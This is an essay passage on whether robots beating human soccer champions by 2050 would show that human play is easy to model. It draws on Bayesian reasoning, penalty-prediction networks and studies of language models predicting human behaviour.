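Two players can do the same thing equally well by different methods. For example, one player might get to a high ball by estimating its speed and direction, calculating where it will land and running there. Another might run so that the tangent of the angle at which they look up at the ball rises at a steady rate, which gets them there without calculating the landing point.

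The second method works because of the geometry. Ignoring air resistance, a ball that stays in the air for a time T and moves forward at speed v has, after time t, a height of ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration of gravity. Its horizontal distance from the landing point is v(T − t). For someone standing at the landing point, the tangent of the viewing angle is height divided by distance:

tangent = ½gt(T − t) / v(T − t) = gt / 2v

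The tangent of the angle at which a player looks up at a ball in the air rises steadily if the ball is coming straight to them. If the rise speeds up, the ball will go over their head, and if it slows down, the ball will fall short. A player who keeps moving so that the rise stays steady will reach the ball without knowing where it will land.

In ordinary play, calculating the landing point and relying on the viewing angle both get a player to the same place, so counting catches or headers can't show which method a person uses. If something hides the ball halfway through its flight, a player who has calculated the landing point can keep running to it, while one who relies on the viewing angle no longer knows where to go. A robot that always reached the ball might use either method, or a third that people don't use.

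Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, make the same point about large AI models that give humanlike answers in psychology experiments. In the terms of the vision scientist David Marr, a model can match people at the computational level, by solving the same problem, but differ from them at the algorithmic level, by representing the problem differently or taking different steps. Shah and colleagues consider one model that behaves like people to be at most a proof of possibility. The evidence is stronger if the model also gets the most revealing cases right, and if researchers remove or change parts of it to find out which ones it needs to behave like a person.

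Researchers could test how well a soccer robot models a human player by hiding the ball, delaying the robot's camera or shoving it, and then comparing its mistakes with a person's. A match result includes none of these comparisons. Vision research also gives a reason to doubt that a winning robot would be a good model of humans, because networks that recognised objects better eventually stopped becoming better models of the brain.

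### How far a win should change someone's mind

Bayes' theorem can show how much a win should change someone's opinion. Suppose "easy to model" means that a well-funded effort could, by 2050, build a working model of how the human brain and body produce movement, and "hard to model" means it would take much longer. An undecided person gives each a probability of 50%.

Suppose also that robots would win by 2050 with a probability of 0.8 if humans are easy to model and 0.5 if they are hard. A win is likelier in the easy case because engineers could borrow ideas from the brain. It is still fairly likely in the hard case because engineers don't need to copy people. If the robots win, the probability that humans are easy to model becomes

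(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 62%

Now suppose researchers instead build a muscle-level model, which simulates a player's nerves and muscles, and it correctly predicts new measurements, such as which muscles a player tightens after a shove in the middle of a kick. The probability of this success might be 0.6 if humans are easy to model and only 0.1 if they are hard, because a wrong model would rarely predict new data well. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%, that humans are easy to model.

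The table adds a win under agreed limits, which rule out some of the easier ways to win. It also shows the effect on a sceptic who starts at 10%. All the probabilities are illustrative.

| Event by 2050 | Probability if easy | Probability if hard | Someone at 50% moves to | Someone at 10% moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots beat the champions | 0.8 | 0.5 | 62% | 15% |
| Robots beat them under limits on speed, strength and senses | 0.5 | 0.2 | 71% | 22% |
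| A muscle-level model predicts new human data | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% | 40% |

The strength of the evidence depends only on how many times likelier it is if humans are easy to model than if they are hard to model. That ratio is 1.6 for an ordinary win and 6 for the muscle-level model. Someone who thinks robots are equally likely to win in either case should not change their mind at all, however impressive the match is. A win would be strong evidence only if robots could hardly win unless humans were easy to model, but chess and the running records both suggest that robots could win even if humans were hard to model.

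### Feints, passes and human teammates

In 2015 Itsuki Noda, then president of the RoboCup Federation, thought that beating humans at soccer would be easier than understanding their intentions. He told Motherboard that to understand those intentions, researchers would need a model of human thinking, better brain science, and theories of how people learn and interact.

RoboCup researchers seem to give low priority to understanding people. In a survey that Rossi and colleagues describe, students and researchers ranked walking and running as both the most important and the most difficult research area for playing against humans in 2050. Human-robot interaction ranked sixth of 12 for difficulty and ninth for importance, and understanding spoken language ranked last for importance. Rossi and colleagues think many researchers overlook the people their robots will have to play against.

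Such a robot might lack the ability to anticipate feints. Rossi and colleagues report that teams in RoboCup's Middle Size League, whose robots have wheels, typically track opponents by assuming that they keep the same speed and direction. Suppose an attacker running at 5 metres per second cuts sideways at the same speed. After 0.3 seconds, the robot's forecast is wrong by about 2.1 metres. New camera images will correct it, but by then the robot may have stepped the wrong way. To do better, it would have to judge from the attacker's hips and feet how likely a cut is, which means predicting what a person will do half a second ahead.

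A much faster robot could avoid having to predict the attacker's move by waiting for the attacker to commit, much as Sony's table tennis robot relied on quick reactions. Limiting robots' speed and reaction time would therefore make a soccer match fairer and a better test of how well they predict people.

Saving penalties requires prediction even without such limits, because the ball arrives too quickly for a goalkeeper to wait for the kick. *Predicting Soccer Penalty Kick Direction Using Human Action Recognition*, a 2025 paper, cites research in which 78% to 86% of kickers chose their side in advance and ignored the goalkeeper. Those kickers can still give away their choice. Ranasinghe and Ranasinghe (2025), in *Predicting Penalty Kick Direction Using Multi-Modal Deep Learning with Pose-Guided Attention*, trained a network on match videos of 755 penalties to predict whether the ball would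 go left, right or down the middle. It was right 89% of the time when the video ended just before the kick, 76% when it ended a little earlier and 60% when it ended earlier still. The test had only 113 kicks, so the true accuracy for the best result could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 94%.

A goalkeeper that could use such a forecast would have a much better chance. Ranasinghe and Ranasinghe set the end of each video by the distance between the foot and the ball rather than by time, but if the forecast came 0.3 seconds before the kick, the keeper would have 0.67 seconds to move, after adding the ball's 0.39-second flight and subtracting 0.02 seconds for computation. Moving 2 metres in that time takes an acceleration of about 0.9 g, roughly what a sprinter manages out of the blocks. A robot that reacted instantly once the ball was struck would need 2.6 g. The keeper would still have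 to judge the height of the shot, and kickers who knew about the forecast would try to disguise their run-up.

Robots need much less understanding of people to pass to each other, because they can run the same program and announce their plans by radio. *B-Human '26* (2026) describes how the Bremen team extended its teamwork from three or five players a side to eleven. *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer* (2025) reports cooperative passing by the humanoid ARTEMIS, which used hand-designed models of the game. Against human opponents, a passer would also have to predict whether a defender will step in front of the ball.

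Passing to a human teammate is harder. A pass at 15 metres per second takes 1.3 seconds to travel 20 metres, and a player running at 7 metres per second covers more than 9 metres in that time. The robot has to aim at where the person will be, and the person has to guess where the robot expects them to go. Rossi and colleagues point out that people communicate through speech, gestures and posture, so the robots can't rely on a fixed list of signals. They call the balance between reacting and anticipating in teams of humans and robots a completely open problem.

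Experiments with mixed teams go back at least to 2006, when Brenna Argall, Manuela Veloso and colleagues described a game in which people and robots played together on Segways, which are self-balancing two-wheeled vehicles. A 2022 rule in the Middle Size League lets a person replace a robot. The 2050 goal does not require robots to play with human teammates, so they could reach it and still be poor at the cooperation that Noda most wanted.

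Human players would also predict the robots. Rossi and colleagues cite evidence that drivers become more reckless around self-driving cars because they expect the cars to put safety first. A player who knew a robot would always avoid a collision could run straight at it and take the ball. Rossi and colleagues suggest that robots should weigh the risk of injury against the benefit of each challenge and adapt to how roughly their opponents play. That would require some model of those opponents.

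Each year after the Middle Size League final, the winning robots play a human team of RoboCup trustees. Robots first scored against the trustees in 2014 and have scored several goals since, but the trustees were still unbeaten when Rossi and colleagues wrote in 2024.

### Can a machine learn about people without meeting them?

In 2012 the AI researcher William Uther argued that a model of people would be slow to build. Social skills require an understanding of humans, and nobody has an abstract mathematical model of a human to load into a machine. A machine could therefore learn about people only by interacting with them, which takes time and willing people. Once it had a good model, it could plan how to deal with people by computation alone, so even an infinitely powerful machine would be limited by how fast it could collect experience. Talking to everyone on Earth at once would speed this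 up, but some learning has to happen in sequence. For instance, it takes a year to find out how a person's trust changes over a year.

Large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in large amounts of human writing, are evidence against part of this argument. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in Nature in 2026, tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. The study had GPT-4 answer as the participants would, then compared the 469 effects in the model's answers with the real ones. The predictions were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts, and they stayed accurate for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues,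 reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects.

GPT-4 did not have to experiment on anyone to make these predictions, so Uther's "only" was too strong. But its training text was a record of people dealing with one another, so people had already supplied the experience. GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects. It was less accurate on a second set of 15 very large studies, though still about as accurate as experts.

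Direct records of behaviour help a good deal in modelling people. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues further trained language models on 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants. The best model's predictions were 36% closer to the spread of people's answers in studies it had not seen. An earlier model, Centaur, was trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that Centaur predicted new participants better than specialised psychological models did.

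Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether language models follow a change in meaning by altering a few words in each of 30 short moral scenarios. In one, a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", which they changed to "to shave him". This change raised people's average rating from −2.94 (clearly wrong) to 0.48 (roughly neutral), but GPT-4o-mini's hardly moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. Centaur's answers also differed noticeably from people's. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even then, so newer ones may not make this particular mistake.

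Schröder and colleagues also cite a mathematical proof that no feasible method can learn, from observation alone, to respond as humans do to every possible input. This matters less for soccer, because a robot defender needs good predictions only for the situations that come up in a match and can tolerate some errors.

Predicting one person is harder than predicting an average. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments. Given some of a person's records, it predicted their other answers and choices correctly 50.4% of the time on average, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for leading general language models. Ye and colleagues think the general models do worse because their training rewards helpful and socially acceptable answers, which hides how much people differ.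 Chiron never interacted with the people it predicted. Its advantage came from better data about people and training designed for the task.

All these tests concern what people write or choose, while a soccer player has to predict what a body will do in the next second. Chess is a useful intermediate case because researchers have records of millions of moves. *Otter* (2026) reports that Maia, a program trained on human games, predicted people's moves better than a strong chess engine weakened to their level, so weakening an engine is not enough to make it play like a person. Otter improves the predictions by also using the earlier moves and the time on the clock. *Chessformer* (2026) describes Maia-3, which learned from fast online games played between 2023 and 2025. Researchers were therefore still working on predicting human chess almost thirty years after Deep Blue won.

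Soccer has similar records. *Evaluating Soccer Player Movements Using the Attacker-Defender Model* (2025) uses data from 306 matches in Japan's top league to fit a model of how a dribbler and the nearest defender move. It fits the model to one player at a time while keeping the opponent on the path they actually took. This makes the fitting easier, but a robot defender would move in ways that no defender in the data did, and the attacker would respond to those movements.

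Uther's argument is strongest here, because nobody has recordings of champions playing against good humanoids, and people behave differently against machines. One Olympic medallist, for example, saw no point in trying to discourage a table tennis robot. A robot team could learn a lot from old matches, but it would have to play strong human teams to learn how they play against robots.

Interaction can also help a robot work out what someone is trying to do at that moment. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, programmed robots to steer people towards situations in which different goals would lead to different next actions. Suppose an attacker is equally likely to want to go left or right. Running straight ahead fits both plans, so a defender can't infer the attacker's goal from it. Now suppose the defender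 moves so that an attacker who wants to go left would turn left 90% of the time, and one who wants to go right would turn left only 10% of the time. Seeing a left turn then raises the probability that the attacker wants to go left from 50% to 90%.

Ghose and colleagues tested the method in a cooking task and in hide-and-seek. The robots identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than robots using other methods, including passive observation. But the researchers gave the robots a list of possible goals and ways to pursue each, so the robots learned only which of them applied. The researchers also assumed that people kept the same goal throughout, whereas a good dribbler often changes plan because the defender has moved.

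### If robots have not won by 2050

The illustrative numbers used earlier are misleading about failure, because they include little probability of failure for reasons unrelated to modelling humans. They imply that failure by 2050 has a probability of 0.2 if humans are easy to model and 0.5 if they are hard. Failure would therefore lower an undecided person's probability that humans are easy to model from 50% to about 29%, a bigger change than a win would cause.

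There are many such causes. Batteries might not last through a match with enough sprinting, sponsors might stop paying, or the champions might refuse to play because they could be injured. Rossi and colleagues note that powerful hydraulic robots can cost more to develop than universities can afford, and that adding joints makes a robot more expensive and harder to control. In 2015 Polani said that a faulty battery, a software fault or overheating could put a whole team out of a tournament.

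Suppose causes like these have a 40% chance of preventing a win, whether humans are easy or hard to model. The probability of a win falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 in the easy case and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 in the hard case, so the probabilities of failure are 0.52 and 0.70. Failure now lowers an undecided person's confidence that humans are easy to model only from 50% to about 43%. A win still raises it to 62%, because the ratio between 0.48 and 0.30 is still 1.6. The overall chance of a win is 39%, which fits better with the forecasts that imply a chance below 55%.

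The reason for a failure would therefore matter more than the failure itself. If robots could beat professionals only when people steered them, the problem would lie in perception or decisions. If autonomous robots won their first matches against professionals but lost once opponents had studied them, the likely weakness would be in predicting people and adapting to them. If the work stopped in 2035 because the money ran out, the failure would show little about any of these abilities.
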